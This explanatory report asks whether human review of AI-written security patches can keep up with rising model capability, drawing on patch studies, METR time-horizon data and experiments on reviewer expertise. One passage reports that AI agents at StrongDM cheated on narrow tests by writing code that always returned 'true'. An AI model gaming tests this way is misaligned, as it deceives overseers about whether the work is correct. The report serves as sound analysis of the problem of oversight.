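# Can human review of AI-written security fixes keep pace with AI capability?

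## How AI security fixes are made and reviewed

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break one of a program's security guarantees, for example by reading another user's data or running code on someone else's machine. Developers remove a vulnerability by changing the program's source code, a change called a patch or fix. In 2026, large language models find many of these flaws and write many of the patches, but a person usually still decides whether a patch goes into the program. In open-source projects, where anyone may read the code and propose changes, that person is a maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes and is often an unpaid volunteer.

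The work of fixing security bugs has grown quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), which links the rise in browser fixes to reports of bugs that AI discovered. People check that a reported bug is real and that a proposed fix is right, two jobs that news coverage often merges. Both take time from the same few people, but they require different evidence, and someone can do one well and the other badly.

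### From finding to installed fix

A small invented example makes the path easier to follow. Suppose a web service, written in the language C, keeps each user's display name in a space of 16 bytes:

```c
struct user {
    char   name[16];
    size_t name_len;
};

void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len) {
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);    /* copies len bytes, even if len > 16 */
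    u->name_len = len;
}

int sign_up(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len) {
    set_name(u, src, len);
    return 0;
}

int change_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len) {
    set_name(u, src, len);
    return 0;
}
```

The function `set_name` copies as many bytes as its caller requests. If a name is longer than 16 bytes, the extra bytes overwrite adjacent memory. This is a buffer overflow, a well-known way to crash a program or take it over.

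An AI model reads the code and reports that sign-up accepts a name of any length. This report is a candidate finding, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has confirmed. The next step is triage, which means confirming that the bug is real, judging its severity and removing duplicate reports. The best evidence is a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw, which here would be a sign-up request with a 200-byte name. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that exploiting flaws, which is normally what attackers do, is useful to defenders for this reason. According to the blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, the Linux kernel project now requires such evidence, in the form of a verified reproducer, with every AI-found bug. The project also has these reports sent to maintainers in public, reasoning that a flaw several people can find on the same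 day with similar tools is not secret.

Software can do part of the triage. OpenSSF recommends searching for bugs and confirming them in separate steps, because an AI agent that attempts both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. The reports that reach maintainers have also improved. Josh Aas, writing for ISRG, the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, says in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that most AI reports in 2025 were probably worthless, but that a report in 2026 probably points to a real bug. Aas adds that the reports still commonly get severity or exploitability wrong, so a person who trusts that the bug is real may still have to work out how much it matters.

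A pilot by Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, shows one way to divide the work between AI and people. GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) reports that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. According to a Taiwanese news account, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checking took about two days per project. Few projects have seven researchers to check AI findings for them, and elsewhere the maintainer does this work.

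The confirmed report then goes to the project, usually in private, so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before a fix exists. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes only after a set time or once the project has fixed the flaw. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that researchers are using GitHub's private channel at record scale.

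The patch's author may be a model, the researcher who found the bug or the maintainer. Increasingly, the researcher or maintainer directs a model to write it. The author submits the patch as a pull request, a proposed change that shows the removed and added lines side by side. Automated systems compile the program, run the project's existing tests and try the proof of concept again. A maintainer then reads the change and accepts it, requests a revision or rejects it. OpenSSF advises projects to always require both automated tests and human review before accepting an AI patch.

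Accepting a patch, or merging it, puts the change into the project's main code, but users remain exposed until the project publishes a release containing the fix and whoever runs the software installs it. In the Microsoft and GitHub pilot, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities by 15 November 2026, but only 14 of those fixes had gone out in a release, according to 商傳媒. The CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts much of the software behind cloud computing, expects the volume of patches to put heavy strain on the world's systems for release, upgrade and compliance. Human review is therefore one of several steps where fixes can pile up, though it is the last chance to stop a wrong fix before it enters the code.

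### Plausible patches and correct patches

Suppose the model answers the report about long names with this change:

```c
int sign_up(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len) {
    if (len > 16) return -1;      /* the patch */
    set_name(u, src, len);
    return 0;
}
```

The patched program compiles, and it passes the existing tests because none of them uses a long name. The 200-byte sign-up request that used to corrupt memory now gets an error. A patch that compiles and passes the available tests is called a plausible patch, whether or not it is right. This one is wrong because an attacker can still sign up with a short name and then change it to a long one, since `change_name` leads to the same unchecked copy.

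A correct patch closes every route to the vulnerability, adds no new one and keeps the program's intended behaviour. Here it would put the check where the copying happens:

```c
int set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len) {
    if (len > sizeof u->name) return -1;
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);
    u->name_len = len;
    return 0;
}
```

Both callers would also have to pass the error back to the user. The plausible patch is hard to review because its one new line is sensible and the mistake is in a function that the pull request does not show. To catch it, the reviewer has to find what else calls `set_name` and read that code.

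Real patches show the same gap between blocking an exploit and fully repairing the flaw. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, David A. Wheeler's guide for the OpenSSF, describes a dispute over a 2026 study by the password-manager company 1Password. The study tested AI systems only on complex vulnerabilities and found that they fully removed the flaw without materially changing the program's behaviour 26.0% of the time. In 53.9% of cases they left the flaw in place, added another, or did both. The security firm Trail of Bits objected that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that the study had not used the models' highest reasoning settings. After excluding cases where the agent seemed to have used the project's own published fix, Trail of Bits found that 86% of the patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit. Its objections give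 reason to think that 26% is too low for a well-run system, but the two percentages measure different outcomes and do not cover exactly the same cases. Trail of Bits itself warned that blocking the supplied exploit, as the sign-up patch above does, falls short of a full repair.

A third analysis that Wheeler cites, PatchBench, tried to measure correctness directly for vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. It guarded against models reciting memorised fixes, and it checked that a patch fixed the underlying flaw, not just the failure triggered by the example input. Under these conditions, AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best one solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any system.

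Ordinary bug fixing has a similar gap. In a study published in March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review AI patches that had passed the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems. The maintainers would not have merged many of them. Maintainers also turn down working code for its style, so a refusal does not prove a patch was wrong. METR also checked 27 problems for the opposite error and found only one where the grader had rejected a valid patch. Tests of this kind seem to let bad patches through much more often than they block good ones.

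### What makes a fix sophisticated

The easiest fixes change one line or a few adjacent lines, and Wheeler judges AI especially good at these once someone has identified what needs fixing. The 1Password study counted a fix as complex if it required substantial changes across several files, functions or code paths. Fixes that span more files are harder to review because each file has its own callers and assumptions, and the reviewer has to keep them all in mind at once.

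The check in `set_name` is also the better fix because it removes the root cause, while the check in `sign_up` treats only one symptom. OpenSSF lists patching superficial symptoms among the frequent faults of AI fixes, along with breaking neighbouring features. But root-cause fixes can be harder to approve, which gives a hurried maintainer some reason to prefer the worse patch. The `set_name` patch changes what the function returns, so a reviewer has to recheck all the code that calls it, whereas the `sign_up` patch can be read in ten seconds.

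The hardest ingredient to see is a rule that nobody wrote down. Even the better patch is correct only if the rest of the program uses `name_len` to find where a name ends. Suppose an old export tool elsewhere in the program ignores `name_len` and reads each name until it reaches a zero byte, the traditional end-of-text marker in C. A name of exactly 16 bytes passes the new check but leaves no room for the zero, so the export tool reads on into the neighbouring memory and may leak what it finds there. The true limit is 15 bytes plus a zero. A maintainer who remembers the export tool would know this, but nobody could learn it from `set_name` alone.

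Developers had this problem with earlier tools. In the 2024 user study *Closing the Gap*, they tried an AI assistant in their code editor that detected vulnerabilities and proposed fixes. Of the proposed fixes, 75% were unsuitable to apply unchanged, including some that worked but did not suit the codebase. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Wheeler still counts local context among their weak points in 2026.

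### Two meanings of keeping pace

Keeping pace with AI can refer to throughput, which is whether people review fixes as fast as they arrive, or to depth, which is whether reviewers still catch the wrong ones. The natural measure of depth is the catch rate, the share of wrong fixes that a reviewer rejects. It should be read alongside the false rejection rate, the share of correct fixes that a reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

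Maintainers are under obvious pressure to review more reports. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the OpenSSF, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and said some now get hundreds at once. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick told the organisers of the Microsoft and GitHub pilot that reading and understanding one security report typically took 30 minutes to an hour, before any repair began. At that rate, three reports take up to three hours, and a hundred take 50 to 100 hours.

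A project can clear its backlog of patches by reviewing each one in less depth. Imagine a maintainer who receives 40 AI patches a week, ten of them wrong. At five minutes per patch, the maintainer can review them all in one afternoon. But if five minutes is only enough to catch two of the wrong patches, the other eight go into the program every week. A colleague who spends half a day on each patch might catch nine in ten of the wrong ones, but would review only ten patches a week, so the backlog would grow by 30 a week. Reviews can also lose depth when the number of patches stays the same. If the patches become more sophisticated and the reviewer spends the same time on each, the reviewer still keeps up but catches a smaller share of the wrong ones.

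Throughput is also much easier to observe than depth of review. A project's records show how many patches are waiting and for how long, but a wrong patch that was merged looks the same as a right one until someone finds the flaw. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) had to examine the code itself to assess depth in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They collected 675 security-related pull requests that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, in data running to August 2025. Maintainers had merged 52.4% and closed 32.4% without merging, and 15.1% were still open. The researchers ran Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for known patterns of weakness, on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the pull request introduced at least one new alert, and maintainers had merged many of these. When maintainers rejected a pull request, the reason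 was often inactivity or missing tests.

An alert is weaker evidence than a confirmed vulnerability, and over a third of these alerts concerned inefficient text-matching patterns, which can slow a program to a halt but seldom give an attacker control. The scanner also could not check whether a pull request fixed the flaw it was meant to fix, so it would have passed the sign-up patch. Still, the figures are enough to conclude that a decision on a pull request is poor evidence of a thorough check.

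### How fast model capability is rising

The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, using newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold rise each year.

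The trend is more certain than any single figure. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its earlier set took a person eight hours or more, and Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times in the newer set are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for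 AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR's results on general software tasks suggest that models can take on steadily larger pieces of work, and so can attempt fixes that span many files. The tasks do not test security review or measure how well a person can check a model's output. The headline time horizon also counts a task as done when the answer passes a check, which for a security fix would show only that the patch is plausible.

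## Four answers to whether human review can keep pace

METR's time horizon describes only the models. People in software security disagree about whether reviewers can match them, and a little arithmetic shows where they part. Let P be the number of AI-written patches that reach a project in a week, m the hours of expert attention each patch needs if the reviewer is to catch most of the wrong ones, and H the hours that qualified reviewers have to give. Review keeps pace, in both throughput and depth, as long as

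P × m ≤ H

The colleague in the earlier example, who spent half a day on each patch, would need 20 working days to get through each week's 40 patches.

Almost everyone in the debate expects P to keep rising. Some think nothing will bring m and H into line with it. Others think m can fall a long way if reviewers judge what happens when the patched program runs, instead of reading every line. Advocates of mathematical proof and of automatic merging want to stop spending expert time on each patch. Several maintainers say approving fixes was never the main problem, because the work piles up before and after approval. The positions overlap, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supports two of them.

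### Review is falling behind, and the gap will widen

Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a firm that audits code, argues in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* that AI has made it easy to produce both code and security findings, but someone still has to spend time working out whether an attacker can reach a flaw and what harm would follow. When that work falls behind, SRLabs argues, teams start to measure themselves by how many items they close and lose sight of the risk.

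SRLabs illustrates this with OpenSC, a smart card library. A proposed change replaced a text-joining function partly because automated scanners flag it. One developer saw the change as a way to silence the scanners, not necessarily to improve security. This is a single case and that interpretation is open to dispute, but it shows how a project could process many reports without becoming much safer.

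In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result is tied to human time and experience. The difference between the two rates matters more than the exact rates. If a project's patches double every year and its reviewers' hours grow by 10% a year, a reviewer who can spend an hour on each patch today will have 33 minutes next year, 18 the year after and 10 the year after that.

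Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer juniors who can become reviewers. Current experts also turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. AI could be used to check AI, but the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. These are theoretical conclusions about what follows if verification stays tied to human time, and the paper does not measure how long anyone takes to review a security patch.

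Maintainers describe the same problem from experience. *Surviving the AI Slopageddon* (2026), from the Linux Foundation's OpenChain project, says that "writing code is now infinite, but checking it is not." In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, recalls that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, even if reviews sat in a queue. He points to OpenClaw, an AI agent project that had more than 2,500 pull requests open in February 2026. Past a certain point, many of these are too out of date to merge, and their authors may have lost interest.

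Ronacher's first remedy is to limit incoming pull requests. The maintainers of the coding tool Pi automatically close pull requests from people they do not already trust. This lowers P in the arithmetic above. It works well for new features, which can wait, but turning away a security fix leaves the flaw in place.

Ronacher's deeper concern is accountability. If a machine cannot be held responsible for software, a person has to be, and that person needs to understand what the machine wrote. Ronacher can imagine machines writing and reviewing changes overnight and people rubber-stamping them in the morning, but finds that future unappealing and admits to not knowing what should replace current practice.

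There is also reason to think m will rise. The research paper behind the 1Password patch study, which Wheeler quotes, argues that judging a complex patch with confidence often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. If so, an AI patch saves an expert little effort on the complex fixes, where help would be most welcome, and a run of bad patches wastes the expert's time.

The whole case assumes that m will not fall much, but SRLabs itself says that automated patching might shift the bottleneck if it becomes reliable for narrow classes of flaw. It adds that brittle patching would only give experts more to check.

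### Reviewers can keep up by judging evidence from running code

Anthropic thinks m can fall. 1Password asked the laboratories whose models it had tested for feedback, and Anthropic's comments appear in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Anthropic agreed that AI now generates patches faster than people can verify them. It proposes execution-grounded verification, which means judging a patch by running code against it as well as reading it. Domain experts would remain the final reviewers "at current model capabilities".

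In the display-name example, a reviewer can ask for a test that sends a 200-byte name through every function that leads to `set_name`, instead of searching for other callers by hand. The test of `change_name` fails, and the reviewer rejects the patch. An expert still has to decide whether the tests cover every route and whether the program still behaves as intended. That takes knowledge of the program, but perhaps much less time than tracing each route.

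*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes a service Google has built along these lines. It connects OSS-Fuzz, which runs open-source programs on generated inputs to find crashes, to CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs security flaws. OSS-Fuzz passes the details of a crash to CodeMender, which looks for the root cause and writes a patch. The service then tests the patch in an isolated environment, where it must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests. Google engineers review the result before a maintainer sees it.

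These checks remove many bad patches, and each OSS-Fuzz report includes a real crash. But a patch could pass all three checks and still be only plausible, as the one-line change to `sign_up` would. Google's engineers therefore still need to review the patches, though Kilian and Ingram call this review "a temporary measure" for the beta phase. The service also covers only memory errors in C and C++, where a crash gives unusually clear evidence, whereas a flaw that lets one customer read another's invoices may not cause a crash.

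Advice to open-source projects supports the same answer. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide for maintainers and researchers, accept that models can find flaws, write patches and review code at a scale no human team can match. CNCF (2026), in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery*, asks anyone who reports a bug to build a working proof of concept, test a suggested fix against it and check everything personally before filing. This adds the reporter's hours to H, where previously the maintainer did nearly all the work. Yan (2026), in *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, a talk by a member of Anthropic's technical staff, calls for a safe testbed and independent verification as steps towards a reviewed patch.

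Evidence from running code can mislead too. CNCF describes proofs of concept in which a model copied part of a project's code into a test and attacked the copy, which doesn't show that the real application is vulnerable. Someone has to check that the test targets the application's actual code, and SRLabs reports from its own audits that such validation and context-setting is still the largest part of the work. SRLabs also wants a reproducer or a failing test with each finding, so it disagrees with Anthropic mainly about how much expert time this evidence saves.

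### Guarantees and policies can replace approval of each fix

Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language and proof checker Lean, would have people write specifications, precise statements of what a program must do, instead of reviewing code. De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that code review was inadequate even before AI. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users, went undetected through two years of review. De Moura sees little sense in relying on review now that AI writes far more code. Under this proposal, AI would produce both the code and a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. A small program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

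Proving code correct used to be too expensive for most software. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, whose proof took 20 person-years. Kleppmann expects AI to make such proofs vastly cheaper, and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Hallucination does little harm here, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls this division of labour between model and checker "vericoding".

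Kleppmann concedes that experts would still have to get the specification right. A specification might say that `set_name` must never write outside its 16 bytes. The better of the two display-name patches meets that specification, and an AI could prove that it does, but the old export tool would still need the zero byte that nobody had specified. De Moura replies that writing a proof exposes hidden assumptions, and that a specification is usually easier to write than optimised code. Both points are reasonable, but a proof of one function cannot reveal a rule that matters only to another part of the program.

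Other advocates would drop human approval without waiting for proofs. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) lists the rules of an AI team at the security company StrongDM, including "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team found that its agents cheated on narrow tests, for instance by writing code that always returned "true". It now writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do, and often stores them away from the code so that the agents cannot rewrite them. Another AI model estimates how many of the trial runs would satisfy a user. This statistical judgement is much weaker than the guarantee de Moura has in mind.

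Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach overturns the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulators are not ready for it. Ronacher's worry about accountability applies most strongly here.

The web-hosting company Vercel has been more cautious. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how a model sorts each change by risk and an agent approves the low-risk ones. Before this, people had approved over half of all changes without leaving a comment, so the company called mandatory review "already theater". Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review, compared with two of 513 that people had reviewed.

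Vercel still requires a person to approve changes that affect security, so its experience supports automatic merging only for other kinds of work. Reverts are also a poor measure of security, since people don't revert a change because of a vulnerability they haven't noticed. The model labels 8% of security changes low-risk, although a separate rule sends certain protected files to a person whatever the label. But the one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had flagged and a human reviewer had approved.

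In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) imagine "continuous discovery/continuous repair", in which AI finds and patches vulnerabilities before software goes into use. Organisations might later patch purchased products themselves, without waiting for the vendor. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, 2026) describes networks that repair themselves as soon as an agent finds a flaw. He presents this as the optimistic case, and doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching takes broader testing and understanding.

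Some proposals fall between these and Anthropic's. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Jain (2026) proposes that instead of reading code line by line, reviewers check evidence of whether the change does what it was meant to do, so people would still judge the result. Jain heads Aviator, a company working on AI code verification, and has a commercial interest in the idea, as Anthropic does in patches written by its models.

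### The main constraint lies elsewhere

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, writes in slides from a 6 October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, "the fix itself is usually quick". If most projects work this way, faster review of fixes would do little to reduce the backlog.

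Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, has a similar complaint. In a message quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, he calls the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people report the same bugs after running the same tools. Those who handle the list spend their time forwarding messages or replying that the problem has already been fixed, neither of which involves judging a patch.

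Maintainers also struggle to find the hours, since many are volunteers. Christopher Robinson of the OpenSSF told Axios that a report becomes a burden when it takes two to eight hours that nobody has set aside. *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, written by an unpaid maintainer of several projects, describes choosing between spending the weekend on the backlog and going outside. CNCF therefore asks companies to lend expert staff and to pay for triage and computing.

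*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own bug-hunting programme, lends this view some support. It reports that by 22 May the company had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities, and they had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent and Anthropic expected more fixes soon, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies using another of its tools on their own code had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies not having to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups may have been fixing quite different bugs.

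Work also builds up after a fix is merged. Schneier notes that large organisations test updates before installing them, in case they break something, and that some connected devices cannot take updates. SRLabs agrees that most security work happens between finding a flaw and shipping the fix, but it is more pessimistic because it concludes that this work depends on scarce experts at every stage.

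Stenberg's remark about quick fixes seems to describe experienced maintainers repairing code they know well, since the slides also say that AI reports to curl rarely contain a fix. Reviewing a stranger's AI-written patch to a less familiar program could take far longer. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down wanted more time to design patches. Serious bugs from that programme took an average of two weeks to patch, though much of that time may have been waiting.

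The constraint can also move over time. CNCF reports that many projects are stuck at triage, but that Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, has more developed procedures and is starting to get stuck on fixes. CNCF expects the constraint to move to each later stage in turn. Stenberg could therefore be right about curl in 2026 even if other projects, or curl itself a few years later, have too few people to judge fixes.

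### Six questions that divide the answers

The inequality P × m ≤ H helps turn these disagreements into questions of fact. The first three are about m, the next two are about H and the other demands on it, and the last is about whether the inequality has to hold.

1. How much does expertise raise a reviewer's catch rate? If specialists catch far more wrong fixes than ordinary developers do, only specialists' hours should count towards H.
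2. Can people reliably judge a fix that they could not have written? Anthropic's advice requires that they can, given good evidence. The 1Password paper suggests that for complex fixes they often cannot.
3. How many wrong fixes do tests, AI reviewers and proofs catch, and do they miss the same ones as each other? The answer determines how much expert time a project can safely save.
4. Is the pool of qualified reviewers shrinking? Catalini and colleagues predict that it will, as AI takes over the routine work on which juniors learn.
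5. How much does it cost to review a fix, compared with confirming the bug? Stenberg's position depends on confirmation taking most of the time.
6. Does waiting for review do users more harm than merging a wrong fix? If it does, a project might be right to merge some fixes that nobody has had time to review.

SRLabs says its outlook could change if automated patching became reliable for at least some classes of flaw. Those who expect the gap to widen would also have to reconsider if reviewers spent less time on each patch and still caught as many wrong ones, especially if this held as the patches became more sophisticated.

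Two findings could undermine Anthropic's position. Experts who see test results might approve as many wrong patches as experts who only read the code, in which case execution-grounded verification would not solve the problem. Or the experts might catch almost nothing that automated checks missed, which would leave little reason to keep them as final reviewers. The phrase "at current model capabilities" suggests that Anthropic has allowed for this second possibility.

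Kleppmann and de Moura's argument would be weaker if specifications left out important things so often that fixes with valid proofs were wrong about as often as fixes people had reviewed. Supporters of automatic merging would have to give up some of their claims if investigators traced serious vulnerabilities to changes that no person had seen. Their case would be stronger if attackers routinely exploited flaws while correct fixes waited for approval.

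Stenberg's claim should be the easiest to test, because it concerns which step takes the most time. If a project automates most of its triage and its fixes then spend more time waiting for a reviewer than at any other step, review has become the constraint. Short waits would support Stenberg only if someone also checked the merged fixes and found few of them wrong.

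## How reviewer expertise affects the detection of wrong fixes

If experts catch far more wrong fixes than other developers do, a project gains little by adding reviewers who lack expertise. But expertise can mean years of writing and reviewing software, knowledge of how attackers break programs, or familiarity with a particular codebase and its history. In the display-name example, general experience helps a reviewer trace the code from `change_name` to the unchecked copy, and security knowledge gives the reviewer a reason to look. Seeing that a 16-byte name is still too long requires familiarity with the codebase, because the reviewer has to remember the old export tool.

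Researchers could settle this question by giving a mix of correct and wrong AI patches to reviewers who differ in each kind of expertise, then counting how many correct and how many wrong patches they reject. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment yet. Existing experiments each cover part of the problem, mostly with students or with developers reading unfamiliar code.

### How often reviewers recognise a wrong patch

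In the closest experiment, held at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, 72 master's students in computer science judged patches for seven real vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. Older automated repair tools had written the patches, and every patch had passed its project's tests, so the students had to find faults the tests missed. The researchers already knew which patches were correct, partially correct or wrong. A partially correct patch removed the vulnerability but might break something else.

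The students labelled 43% of the wrong patches as wrong and 11% as correct. They labelled only 24% of the correct patches as correct. The effect on merge decisions depends on what happens to the patches they labelled neither correct nor wrong. Merging only the patches labelled correct would give a catch rate of about 89%, but a false rejection rate of about 76%. Merging everything except the patches labelled wrong would give a catch rate of 43%.

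The students had some ability to tell correct patches from wrong ones, but not much. They judged 24% of the correct patches to be correct, compared with 11% of the wrong ones. The researchers found it encouraging that the students recognised wrong patches more readily than correct ones, but that could simply reflect suspicion of patches in general.

These students had little security expertise. 58% had no experience of detecting vulnerabilities and 77% had no experience of security testing. The course gave them about 90 minutes of training on how to recognise flaws, so their results are a rough guide to what beginners can do. The experiment included no experts for comparison, so it can't show how much expertise would have helped. The students could also compare up to five patches for the same flaw, whereas a maintainer usually sees one.

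For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals from three software and security companies. They received 93 valid responses, including all 14 from the professionals. Each participant compared a patch by GPT-4o with one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each of four Java vulnerabilities. These included two infinite loops and a bug that let a malicious ZIP archive write files outside the intended folder.

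Both patches in each pair had passed tests for the vulnerability, and the researchers had checked by hand that both fixed it and preserved the program's behaviour. Because none of the patches were wrong, the experiment shows which of two good patches people prefer but can't measure how often they catch a wrong one, as Iannone and colleagues point out.

Students mentioned security in 49% of the reasons they gave, compared with 27% for professionals. Professionals mentioned good coding practices more often (14%, compared with 3% for students). Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took correctness for granted because they knew the patches had passed the tests. This would be a bad habit in a real review queue, where most AI patches will have passed the tests before a person sees them. But the suggestion is based on 56 explanations from 14 people, and trusting the tests did no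 harm in this experiment.

Iannone and colleagues propose a follow-up in which some participants start from a plausible but intentionally wrong patch, to see whether they repeat its errors in their own fix. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a related experiment planned at the University of Trento, in which participants would repair vulnerabilities with and without help from a language model. The researchers would run both ordinary tests and security tests on the repairs, to measure how often people accept a superficial repair that passes only the ordinary tests. So far the Trento team has run a small pilot.

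### General experience and security knowledge

More evidence exists on whether developers notice vulnerabilities in new code. Reviewing a patch also requires deciding whether the original flaw is gone, but a reviewer who can't spot a flaw in 150 lines of new code is unlikely to spot one that a patch adds or leaves behind.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review a short Java change to a system for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security. For 80 participants, the change allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary input field. For the other 66, the program failed to check a number, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from trusting the user's input, and a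 developer can fix them in much the same way.

Participants' success depended heavily on which flaw the code contained. Of the 80 people given code with SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) given the less familiar flaw, an unchecked number. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven found the unchecked number. Even after this warning, 45 of the 66 people given the unchecked number had not found it.

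Years of professional experience made no significant difference. Reviewers did better if they reviewed code often or habitually thought about vulnerabilities while writing code. Taking a security course did not significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other differences. However, among reviewers whose code contained the SQL injection, those with more security training and knowledge were more likely to find it.

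A second experiment tested how much attention matters. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a 160-line change that let people register for a web service. The change had two flaws. It wrote users' unencrypted passwords to a log file when an error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The researchers gave some participants ordinary review instructions and told others that they were interested in security.

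| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |

A one-sentence instruction helped far more than the checklist, which added no measurable benefit even though it included items about both flaws. A shorter checklist tailored to the code did not help significantly either.

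A maintainer who opens a security patch already knows that it concerns security, so the results for people told to focus on security are the better guide. They suggest that a developer who is looking for security flaws finds a well-known type about half the time. The rate may be lower for patches, because a bug report directs the maintainer's attention to one flaw and the patch may contain another.

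Again, neither years of professional experience nor years of using Java made a significant difference. A 2013 experiment had a similar result. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have seemed more skilled partly because they were more willing to report a problem. In patch review, that willingness would lead reviewers to reject more wrong fixes but also more correct ones.

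Experience may still help despite these results. The two later experiments each estimated the influence of more than 15 characteristics from about 150 people, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Years of experience are also a crude measure, since someone can write software for a decade and never deal with a security flaw. But the experiments do rule out using seniority as a substitute for evidence that a reviewer can find vulnerabilities.

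The evidence that security knowledge helps is stronger, though most of it is indirect. Participants in the 2022 experiment who missed the outdated algorithm most often attributed this to a lack of knowledge or experience. The only person who found the logged password under ordinary instructions worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Two security engineers, one with five years of security experience and the other with two, found both flaws when they tried the exercise during its development. Most of the 150 participants did not find both, but two engineers are too few to estimate a catch rate.

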